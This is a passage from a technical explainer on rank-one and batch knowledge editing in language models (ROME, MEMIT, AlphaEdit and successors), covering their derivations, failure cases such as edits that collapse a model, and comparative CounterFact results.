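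Because $V$ cancels, the edit can be computed without a list of the values that a trained layer is supposed to store, which nobody has. The derivation still assumes that $W$ is the least-squares memory for some $V$. Any matrix satisfies this assumption, however it was trained, because it is the exact least-squares memory of its own outputs. With $V = WK$, the formula gives the edit that least disturbs what the layer currently returns, whether or not those outputs are correct.

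### What the inverse key covariance does

The edit changes the output for any other key $k_j$ by $\Lambda$ times the overlap between $k_j$ and the write direction $C^{-1}k_*$. The delta rule writes along $k_*$ itself, including any components that $k_*$ shares with thousands of other keys. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the components of $k_*$ in directions where the stored keys are large and enlarges those in directions where they are small. Among all directions scaled to produce the same output for $k_*$, $C^{-1}k_*$ has the smallest total squared overlap with the stored keys.

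In an appendix, Bau and colleagues suggest another way to see the ROME update. Multiplying every key by $C^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the keys, so that no direction is more common than another. In these coordinates, the update is the delta rule with the step adjusted for the length of the key. $C$ only has to be known up to a constant factor, because doubling $C$ halves the write direction and doubles $\Lambda$, which leaves the change to the matrix the same.

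The two-key memory shows the difference. Its keys are $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the least-squares matrix with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ returns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ for them. Suppose an editor wants $k_2$ to return $(1, 1)$ instead. The error is $(1, 0)$, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

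This direction has no overlap with $k_1$, and its overlap with $k_2$ is $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the denominator is 1.

| Write direction | Change to the matrix, row by row | Recall for $k_2$, wanted (1, 1) | Recall for $k_1$, wanted (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C^{-1}k_2$ (ROME) | (0, 1.25), (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| $k_2$ (delta rule) | (0.6, 0.8), (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0) |

The protection is perfect here only because there are no more keys than dimensions. Suppose there is a third stored key, $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $k_2$, and the error to correct is again $(1, 0)$. ROME's write direction becomes $(0.3, 0.8)$, with a denominator of 0.82. The delta rule, which writes along $k_2$, would shift the first component of the recall for $k_1$ by 0.6 and leave the recall for the third key unchanged. ROME shifts that component by 0.37 for $k_1$ and by −0.29 for the third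 key. This reduces the total squared damage from 0.36 to 0.22 but spreads it over both keys. If the third key is $(0, 1)$ instead, $C^{-1}k_2$ points in the same direction as $k_2$, so ROME makes the same write as the delta rule.

A trained layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so an edit always changes its outputs for other keys too. Under the update formula, the squared changes in output, summed over all stored keys, equal $|v_* - Wk_*|^2 / (k_*^T C^{-1} k_*)$. For $n$ keys in $d$ dimensions, the denominator averages $d/n$, so an edit to a typical key changes the output for each of the others by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the error it corrects. In GPT-2 XL, where $d$ is 6,400, that is about 1/80 of the error.

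This average covers tokens of every kind, and related subjects such as CounterFact's neighbours can fare much worse.

### Finding the key, the value and the covariance

The formula needs three inputs, and the model stores none of them in readable form.

Meng and colleagues compute the key by running the model on short texts that end with the subject, such as a few random words followed by "Space Needle", and reading the input to the output matrix at the last subject token, "le". In GPT-2 XL they do this at layer 18, near the centre of the range that causal tracing had identified. They average the key over 20 texts with different openings (the paper's main text says 50) because the words before a name affect its vector. Without the random openings, the combined score on CounterFact was 86.1 instead of 89.2. Using longer openings, or more of them, made almost no difference.

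Words after the name don't affect this key, so the layer returns the new value for both "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle can be found in". Paraphrase tests that keep the subject's name therefore favor ROME. Another name for the same tower would produce a different key. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) argues that a model's own vectors make poor editing keys in general, because they are too sensitive and not specific enough, and proposes training a separate component to supply the keys.

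The value is harder, because no vector for "is in Paris" exists anywhere to copy. Meng and colleagues search for one by gradient descent. They replace the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, let the rest of the network run, and adjust $z$ to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\,D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

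Here $P$ is the original model and $P_z$ is the model with $z$ in place. The first term rewards a high probability for the new object $o_*$, "Paris", after the prompt $p$ with each of the $N$ random openings $x_j$. The second term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones on a different prompt, $p'$, of the form "Space Needle is a", and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. It is included because the edited model should place the Space Needle in Paris but still describe it as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights, and the best $z$ becomes $v_*$.

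The edit thus relies on one short prompt to represent everything else the model stores about the subject, and this isn't always enough. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

The use of gradient descent also limits what ROME's results can show about associative memory. Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model output "Paris" before the formula is applied. The formula is used only for the last step, which is to edit the matrix so that it returns that vector for the right key and changes little else. A high efficacy score therefore mostly shows that gradient descent found a good vector, so specificity is the better test of the memory model.

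To estimate $C$, Meng and colleagues ran random Wikipedia articles through GPT-2 XL and collected 100,000 keys from all tokens, not just names. MEMIT, ROME's successor for writing many facts at once, used about 44 million tokens for each layer. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that this takes about six hours for one layer of GPT-J on a single GPU.

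Most of that work is unnecessary for good scores on the standard tests. $C$ has an inverse only if the sampled keys span the whole key space, which takes at least 6,400 keys in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. With only the minimum number of keys, edits got worse. With twice as many, both models' scores on CounterFact nearly matched those from 44 million keys, but Llama-2-7B needed up to ten times the minimum. $C$ is meant to protect the model's other abilities, and Gupta and colleagues didn't check whether a small sample protects them equally well.

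Once $C$ is available, one edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, restoring the original model after each edit. The table compares ROME with plain and capped fine-tuning of one layer and with Mitchell and colleagues' MEND, which trains a second network to turn a correction into a weight change. The score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

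| Model | Editor | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | capped fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 89.2 | 100 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | capped fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
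| GPT-J | ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Nearly every editor in the table inserts the new fact. But plain fine-tuning also applies it to neighbouring subjects, and capped fine-tuning fails on about half the paraphrases. ROME avoids both problems and lowers specificity by only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. This is good evidence that writing along $C^{-1}k_*$ protects other subjects, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the direction from that of the carefully chosen value.

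These scores don't show how far the new object led the old one. In GPT-2 XL, its lead averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edit's own prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

ROME wasn't the best editor on every test. On zsRE, it succeeded on 88.1% of paraphrases, while a version of MEND trained on zsRE questions succeeded on 99.3%.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, whereas the model edited with MEND described Millikan as a medical researcher too. After ROME was used to move Liberty Island to Scotland, the model described the island's surroundings as including "the stunning Loch Lomond".

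Fifteen volunteers also compared text generated after ROME edits with text generated after capped fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. This loss of fluency had not shown up in the automatic fluency score.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

ROME shows that one matrix in the middle of the network can store a new association, and that later layers will use it in sentences the editor never specified. It also shows that a subject's key is distinct enough that its association can be changed without changing those of most neighbouring subjects. Both are predictions of the memory model that could have turned out to be wrong.

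Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at almost any layer of GPT-J, so a successful edit does not show that the old fact was stored in the edited matrix.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how successful edits can mislead, though it concerns truthfulness and attention heads instead of facts and MLP layers. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads had much less effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in particular heads.

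Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all layers. Five of 24 random heads matched the full fine-tuning even when edited alone. The chosen heads had looked special only because the first kind of edit was weak.

ROME resembles the second kind of edit because it optimises the value for each fact. Its success at a given layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer had stored the fact. The better results at the last subject token are slightly stronger evidence, but that token may be the best place to write simply because the full name is available there. At earlier tokens the name is incomplete, and at later ones the vector also depends on the wording of the question.

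ROME can also edit models that aren't transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several linear maps inside Mamba, on the grounds that any linear map can serve as an associative memory. This makes the technique very general, but it also means that a successful edit is only weak evidence of how the model was organised before the edit.

### Single edits that wreck a model

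An ordinary ROME edit does almost no harm to a model's general abilities. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, made one edit to Llama-2-7B and ran eight benchmarks covering subjects from mathematics to programming. The average score fell from 32.7 to 32.5.

A few edits destroy the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports such "disabling edits" for ROME, but not for MEMIT or capped fine-tuning. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for them by applying each CounterFact edit to its own fresh copy of the model and measuring that copy's perplexity on ordinary sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The unedited models had perplexities of about 68 (GPT-2 XL) and 50 (GPT-J), and the researchers counted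 anything above 1,000 as a collapse.

Out of 21,919 edits, 77 wrecked GPT-2 XL, 85 wrecked GPT-J and 21 wrecked Llama-2-7B. One of these damaging edits changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. The worst edit to GPT-J raised the model's perplexity to 184,391. It also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to zero, and its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense from 75% to 52%, close to guessing.

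The usual measures had missed this, partly because the published scores are averages and fewer than one edit in 200 is affected. The measures can also be misleading for a single edit. One edit that raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 6,000 got a perfect specificity score and a near-normal fluency score, while another that scored zero for specificity left the model's perplexity unchanged.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in the mathematics and found none. It was in the released program. The formula uses the same key throughout, the average $\bar{k}$ over texts with random openings. The program used $\bar{k}$ for the write direction, but in two other places it used the key $k_o$ from the bare prompt without an opening:

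$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - W k_o)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T k_o}.$$

This makes little difference if the two keys are similar. If they aren't, the write direction hardly overlaps with $k_o$, so the denominator is close to zero and the change becomes enormous.

The same accident can happen in the two-key memory. Let the averaged key be $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that the write direction is $(0, 1.25)$ as before, but let the bare prompt produce the key $(1, 0.04)$. The denominator is then $1.25 \times 0.04 = 0.05$, and dividing by it multiplies the write by 20. The edited matrix returns exactly $(1, 1)$ for the bare prompt, so the edit looks successful when tested on that prompt. For $k_2$, however, the matrix now returns $(0.6, 20)$ instead of the original $(0, 1)$.

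Real collapses show the same pattern. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues measured an average denominator of 0.04 for edits that disabled GPT-2 XL and 9.60 for normal edits, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

They also explained why so few facts trigger it. In nearly all the disabling edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single common word at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these two models its internal vector is very different from those of later tokens. Adding a random opening moves the subject out of the first position, so the averaged key looks normal, unlike the key from the prompt without an opening.

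Llama-2-7B avoids this problem because every text it processes starts with a special marker, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, edits to facts about single-word subjects disabled that model too. With the marker in place, 21 edits still disabled it. These involve names that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

The pattern is regular enough for researchers to produce new cases on purpose. *Butterfly Effect* used GPT-3.5 to write 1,392 false facts about well-known single-word subjects, with the subject at the start of each sentence. About a third of these facts, 469, each wrecked GPT-2 XL in a single edit.

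Using the averaged key everywhere, as the formula requires, stops the collapse. Across the disabling edits to GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71. Gupta and colleagues also compared the original and corrected code on 5,000 separate CounterFact edits. The correction raised GPT-J's combined score from 89.3 to 92.2 and left GPT-2 XL's almost unchanged, at 89.2, so the bug doesn't account for ROME's good results.

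The corrected program still fails to edit most of the difficult facts, because it writes the new value under the averaged key, while a prompt that starts with "Minecraft" produces a different key. Yang and colleagues tested it on the edits that had previously disabled the model, and the model gave the new answer in only 5% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 31% for GPT-J. Putting random text in front of the prompt raised both figures to 100%, but only 17% and 33% of paraphrases then gave the new answer.

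## Writing thousands of facts at once

New facts often arrive together, as when the United States voted on 435 congressional seats, 36 governorships and 35 Senate seats in November 2022. MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' successor to ROME, changes many facts in one calculation. They used it to write the election results into GPT-J, and the edits had an efficacy of 100% and a generalisation score of 94%.

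ROME could only write thousands of facts by repeating single edits, which soon became less reliable. In GPT-J it still worked well after 10 edits, but by 32 edits its scores were falling. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 50.2% of cases, which is about chance. Each ROME edit limits how much it disturbs the model's original keys, but is calculated without accounting for earlier edits.

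### Deriving the batch update

Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $V_1$ their values. ROME requires exact recall of its one new pair. MEMIT adds the new pairs to the old ones and minimises the squared error over both sets:

$$\min_{W'} |W'K - V|^2 + |W'K_1 - V_1|^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares, so the solution satisfies a normal equation that covers all the pairs. With $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change to the matrix,

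$$(W + \Delta)(C + K_1K_1^T) = VK^T + V_1K_1^T.$$

The old matrix satisfies $WC = VK^T$. Subtracting this removes the unknown old values, as it did for ROME, and leaves

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1.$$

Each column of $R$ is the error for one new fact under the old weights. The term $K_1K_1^T$ contains the overlaps among the new keys, so the calculation corrects for crosstalk among the new facts as well as between the new facts and the old memory.

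*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the usual reason for the softer target, which is that thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict with each other or badly damage the model.

### How much of each fact gets written

The two-key memory shows what the softer target costs. It returns $(1, 0)$ for $k_1$ and $(0, 1)$ for $k_2$, and the editor again wants $k_2$ to return $(1, 1)$. ROME achieves this exactly. The MEMIT formula gives

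$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.625 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $k_2$ now returns $(0.5, 1)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. Recall for $k_1$ stays at $(1, 0)$. The old pair for $k_2$ is still among the memories to preserve, so least squares has two conflicting values for one key and averages them.

For a single edit with key $k$, MEMIT writes a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the correction, where $s = k^T C^{-1} k$. In the example, $s = 1$, so MEMIT writes half of the correction. *MetaKE* (2026) derives the batch version, where the matrix $S = K_1^T C^{-1} K_1$ replaces $s$ and the layer's outputs for the new keys change by $R\,S(I+S)^{-1}$ instead of $R$.

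The scale of $C$ therefore matters, although it made no difference to ROME. Meng and colleagues set

$$C = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T],$$

the average over sampled keys multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000. In effect, the new facts compete with 15,000 typical old keys. In the two-key memory, multiplying the weight on the old pairs by 3 would cut the written share from one half to one quarter, and dividing it by 10 would raise the share to 91%. GPT-J shows the same trade-off. A larger $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation, and the combined score peaked at a weight of around 10,000.

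Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 components, so with $\lambda = 15{,}000$, $s$ averages $16{,}384/15{,}000$, or about 1.1. One layer would therefore write only about half of the correction for an average key. The share is probably larger for a subject's name, because names are rarer than the common tokens that dominate the sample.

### Spreading the change over six layers

MEMIT also divides each correction among several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where MLP layers matter most for recall according to causal tracing. The method has three steps.

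1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a target state $z$ for the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. With $z$ in place, the model gives the new answer. The search takes 25 steps, and $z$ may differ from the original state by at most three quarters of that state's length.
2. The program runs the model to collect the keys at layer 3 and the current states $h$ after layer 8. It assigns one sixth of the missing change, $z - h$, to layer 3 and applies the update formula with that layer's own $C$.
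3. The edit at layer 3 changes the inputs to every later layer, so the program runs the model again. It then assigns one fifth of what is still missing to layer 4, one quarter to layer 5, and so on. Layer 8 receives all that remains.

Recomputing the states lets later layers make up for incomplete writes in earlier ones. If every layer wrote only half of its assigned share, and nothing else changed, the six layers would still produce 77% of the wanted change.

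Meng and colleagues spread the edits across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make a model more robust. In their tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Editing late MLP layers or attention layers worked considerably worse, which supports their choice of layers.

### Ten thousand edits

Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, after removing records that assigned two objects to the same subject and relation. The fine-tuning baseline included a penalty on large weights, and ROME made its edits one at a time.

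| Editor | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

MEND has high specificity because it leaves the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning inserts the facts but badly degrades the text the model generates. MEMIT is the only one of these editors that does well on every measure, though it loses almost ten points of specificity. In GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 82.0 overall, with an efficacy of 97.2 and a specificity of 70.8, down from 81.6 before editing.

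Results were similar for the true facts in zsRE. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edit questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly. With ROME, it answered 21.0% of the edit questions correctly, down from 26.4% before any editing.

The whole MEMIT run took 7.4 hours, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME. Searching for target states took 6.5 of MEMIT's hours, but the searches are independent, so a better program could run them in parallel.

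For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised slightly better than MEMIT but lost slightly more specificity. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's constraint that the new fact be stored exactly.

### ROME and MEMIT as one method

If exactness matters, an exact version of the batch update should behave differently from MEMIT. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derived one and called it EMMET. They describe ROME and MEMIT as two treatments of a single objective, which is to preserve the outputs for old keys while memorising new pairs. ROME makes the second part a hard constraint, and MEMIT makes it another squared error. EMMET applies the hard constraint to a whole batch. The Lagrange multiplier argument used for ROME, with one multiplier for each fact, gives

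$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^T C^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^T C^{-1}.$$

With one fact in the batch, this is ROME's formula.

EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically. Gupta and colleagues compared them on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, in batches of up to 10,000 facts, and found small differences only on Llama-2-7B. They had hoped that EMMET's exact edits would do less harm to the model's other abilities, but both methods damaged performance on four general language tasks to a similar degree. They suggest that exactness brings no benefit because each key is only an average over several texts.

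The algebra offers a simpler explanation. The matrix $K_1^T C^{-1} K_1$ is hard to invert accurately, so Gupta and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity, $\alpha I$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. But

$$(K_1^T C^{-1} K_1 + \alpha I)^{-1} K_1^T C^{-1} = K_1^T\,(\alpha C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is MEMIT with the weight on old memories multiplied by $\alpha$. The stabilised EMMET is therefore MEMIT with a tenth of the weight. This also explains why EMMET needed a larger $\lambda$ to reach the same peak score, which Gupta and colleagues put down to its stronger constraint.

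In GPT-2 XL, 10,000 exact constraints on one layer would be impossible anyway, because its key space has only 6,400 dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues also tested MEMIT's update formula separately from its spreading of edits over several layers. For single edits to one layer, ROME had a combined score of 89.6 and MEMIT 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, and both scored 92.3 on GPT-J. Editing a single layer with MEMIT worked for batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B. With larger batches, spreading the edits helped GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not Llama-2-7B.

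### When the new facts interfere with each other

Like ROME, MEMIT gives all facts about one subject the same key, so a batch that moves the Space Needle to Paris and also gives it a new architect supplies two different values for that key. The least-squares solution is then a compromise between the two values. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls this conflict a key collision, and in its tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, edits succeeded less often when the keys in a batch were closer together. One remedy would be to search for a single value that produces all the new facts about a subject.

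Different subjects can interfere too. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, analyse what the layer adds for the key of fact $i$:

$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^T (C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1} k_i,$$

where $r_j$ is the correction meant for fact $j$. Each fact thus receives a mixture of all the corrections in the batch. The mixing does little harm if facts with similar keys also need similar corrections, but gradient descent finds each correction separately and has no reason to arrange this.

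EAMET adds a penalty to that search. For each new fact, the penalty pushes the cosines between the fact's correction and earlier corrections closer to the cosines between the corresponding keys. The update formula stays the same.

Dai and colleagues prove a bound that links each fact's error to the mismatch between these cosines. The bound is weak because it includes a term that is about as large as the correction whenever the edit works. Their experiments are more convincing. They made 200 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B. When they put five tokens of other text before each prompt, average accuracy fell from 98.5% to 84.2%. It was 46% for the ten facts with the greatest mismatch and 94% for the ten with the least.

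The experiments comparing MEMIT with EAMET also use a stricter test than CounterFact's, in which the new object has to be the model's top prediction after each of ten different openings. With 10,000 facts in one batch, MEMIT's efficacy on this test ranged from 25% in Llama-2-7B to 94% in Llama-3-8B. EAMET raised efficacy to 89% in Llama-2-7B and left it almost unchanged in Llama-3-8B. So the interference seems to be severe in some models and minor in others, and MEMIT's good results on GPT-J don't carry over to every model.

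### Writing where the old keys are nearly absent

MEMIT trades off preserving old memories against storing new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) aims to avoid this trade-off by allowing changes only in directions orthogonal to the old keys. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, the layer's output for every old key stays the same, however large the change is.

To find these directions, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of the key covariance $C = KK^T$. An eigenvector's eigenvalue is the total squared overlap of the old keys with that direction, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no old key uses it. With the unused eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the matrix $P = UU^T$ projects any vector onto the free directions. AlphaEdit then minimises

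$$|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1|^2 + |\Delta P|^2 + |\Delta P K_p|^2.$$

The first term fits the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, so the third term protects those edits when batches follow one another. The change that AlphaEdit adds to the weights is

$$\Delta P = R\,K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}.$$

In the two-key memory, the stored keys already span the plane, so $P$ is zero and AlphaEdit can't write anything. If only $k_1 = (1, 0)$ is stored, $P$ keeps the second coordinate and removes the first. An edit to $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ writes along $(0, 0.8)$, which has no overlap with $k_1$. This edit makes 39% of the correction, and a weaker penalty on the size of the change would bring it closer to 100%.

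A real layer has the same problem as the full plane. Fang and colleagues sample 100,000 keys, many more than the layer has dimensions, so strictly empty directions are rare. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate. The summed squared disturbance to the old keys can reach 0.01 times the squared size of the change. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the leakage in Llama-3-8B and found that it grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

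AlphaEdit still did very well in its first tests, in which Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for efficacy, 94.2 for generalisation and 67.9 for specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6. In GPT-J, the efficacy scores were much closer, at 99.8 for AlphaEdit and 98.6 for MEMIT, but AlphaEdit again had the better specificity, at 75.5 to 63.6.

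Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's results on these three measures for all three original models, but not the reported quality of the generated text. Among the newer models they tested, efficacy was 99.8 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which probably distorts the planned change. ROME and MEMIT would have the same problem, since they also assume that the layer's output enters the stream unaltered.

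The free space shrinks as edits accumulate, because each batch adds its keys to $K_p$. In GPT-2 XL, 6,400 edits with independent keys would leave no direction free of earlier edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this loss of free space may be why AlphaEdit's scores had dropped sharply by 5,000 edits.

### Does the projection protect anything?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that AlphaEdit's projection does very little at its default setting. In one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose keys have 14,336 components, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold, so $P$ was almost the identity matrix. Removing the projection hardly changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity over most of the range of penalties they tried, but the weight of the size penalty determined whether the model collapsed or scored well.

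Lowering the threshold makes $P$ remove more directions. This improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, because storing the new facts requires some of the same directions as the old ones.

Fang and colleagues report that adding their projection to MEMIT and two other editors improved editing scores by 28% on average, which seems to contradict this. But AlphaEdit's formula both adds $P$ to MEMIT's and replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, which penalises all changes equally. Yang and colleagues varied the projection and the penalty separately, so their result is better evidence of which one matters.

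This fits poorly with the associative memory account of AlphaEdit, because a penalty on the size of the change explains most of the method's success on this model without using any information about old keys.

FisherEdit keeps the terms for new facts and earlier edits but protects individual weights instead of keys. It estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over 1,000 exam questions, a quantity known as the diagonal Fisher information. Changes to sensitive weights then cost more. Each row of the matrix has its own exact solution,

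$$\delta_i = e_i K_1^T\,(K_1K_1^T + K_pK_p^T + \lambda D_i)^{-1},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to row $i$, $e_i$ is the matching row of $R$, and the diagonal matrix $D_i$ contains the sensitivities of that row's weights. With equal sensitivities for all weights, specificity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 72.2. With the measured ones it was 75.7, so choosing which weights to protect does help, though only by a few points.

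*CrispEdit* (2026) also looks beyond the layer's own outputs, allowing changes in directions where the model's loss is nearly flat even if they alter what the layer returns for old keys. It proves that these changes include all those AlphaEdit would permit with an exact null space, along with others, so AlphaEdit rules out some harmless changes that could store new facts.

### Comparing the batch editors

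The table lists CounterFact results for the main editors that use this algebra. The last column but one gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

| Editor | Fit to new facts | What it protects | Model | Facts | Scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | least squares | outputs for sampled keys | GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 98.9 / 88.6 / 73.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT | least squares | outputs for sampled keys | GPT-NeoX | 10,000 at once | 97.2 / 82.2 / 70.8 | Meng and colleagues |
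| EMMET | exact before stabilising | outputs for sampled keys | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B | up to 10,000 at once | close to MEMIT | Gupta and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | least squares in free directions | sampled keys, earlier edits | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | least squares in free directions | sampled keys, earlier edits | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 in sequence | 99.8 / 90.2 / 73.3 | Yang and colleagues |
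| FisherEdit | least squares | sensitive weights, earlier edits | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 in sequence | 99.9 / 90.9 / 75.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| MEMIT | least squares | outputs for sampled keys | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 at once, stricter test | 93.8 / 62.0 / 77.7 | Dai and colleagues |
| EAMET | least squares, aligned corrections | outputs for sampled keys | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 at once, stricter test | 93.9 / 63.7 / 79.1 | Dai and colleagues |
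| EAMET | least squares, aligned corrections | outputs for sampled keys | Llama-3-8B | 15,000 at once, stricter test | 91.2 / 62.2 / 73.4 | Dai and colleagues |

Rows are directly comparable only if they have the same source and the same number of facts. In those comparisons, FisherEdit is the strongest sequential editor and EAMET is the strongest for one large batch, but neither has a big lead on Llama-3. EAMET's efficacy lead over MEMIT on that model grows from 0.1 points at 10,000 facts to 3.6 at 15,000.

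How the facts are divided up matters more than which of the best editors is used. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's efficacy was 93.8 for 10,000 facts at once, even on the stricter test, but 65.7 for 2,000 facts in batches of 100. Yang and colleagues measured 48.0 on the Instruct version for 1,000 facts in sequence. In a single large batch, the formula can balance all the new keys against each other. AlphaEdit, by contrast, is weak on large batches. For 10,000 facts in a single batch, Dai and colleagues measured an efficacy of 59.0 on Llama-3-8B and 0.5 on Llama-2-7B.

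Some newer methods are designed for much longer runs of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a change to them, and reports strong results over 500 steps of ten edits each. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over 2 million edits, at more than seven times the speed of earlier methods and with less than a quarter of the graphics memory. But when Yang and colleagues ran UltraEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its efficacy was 52.4 after only 1,000 CounterFact edits.

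## Why repeated edits damage a model

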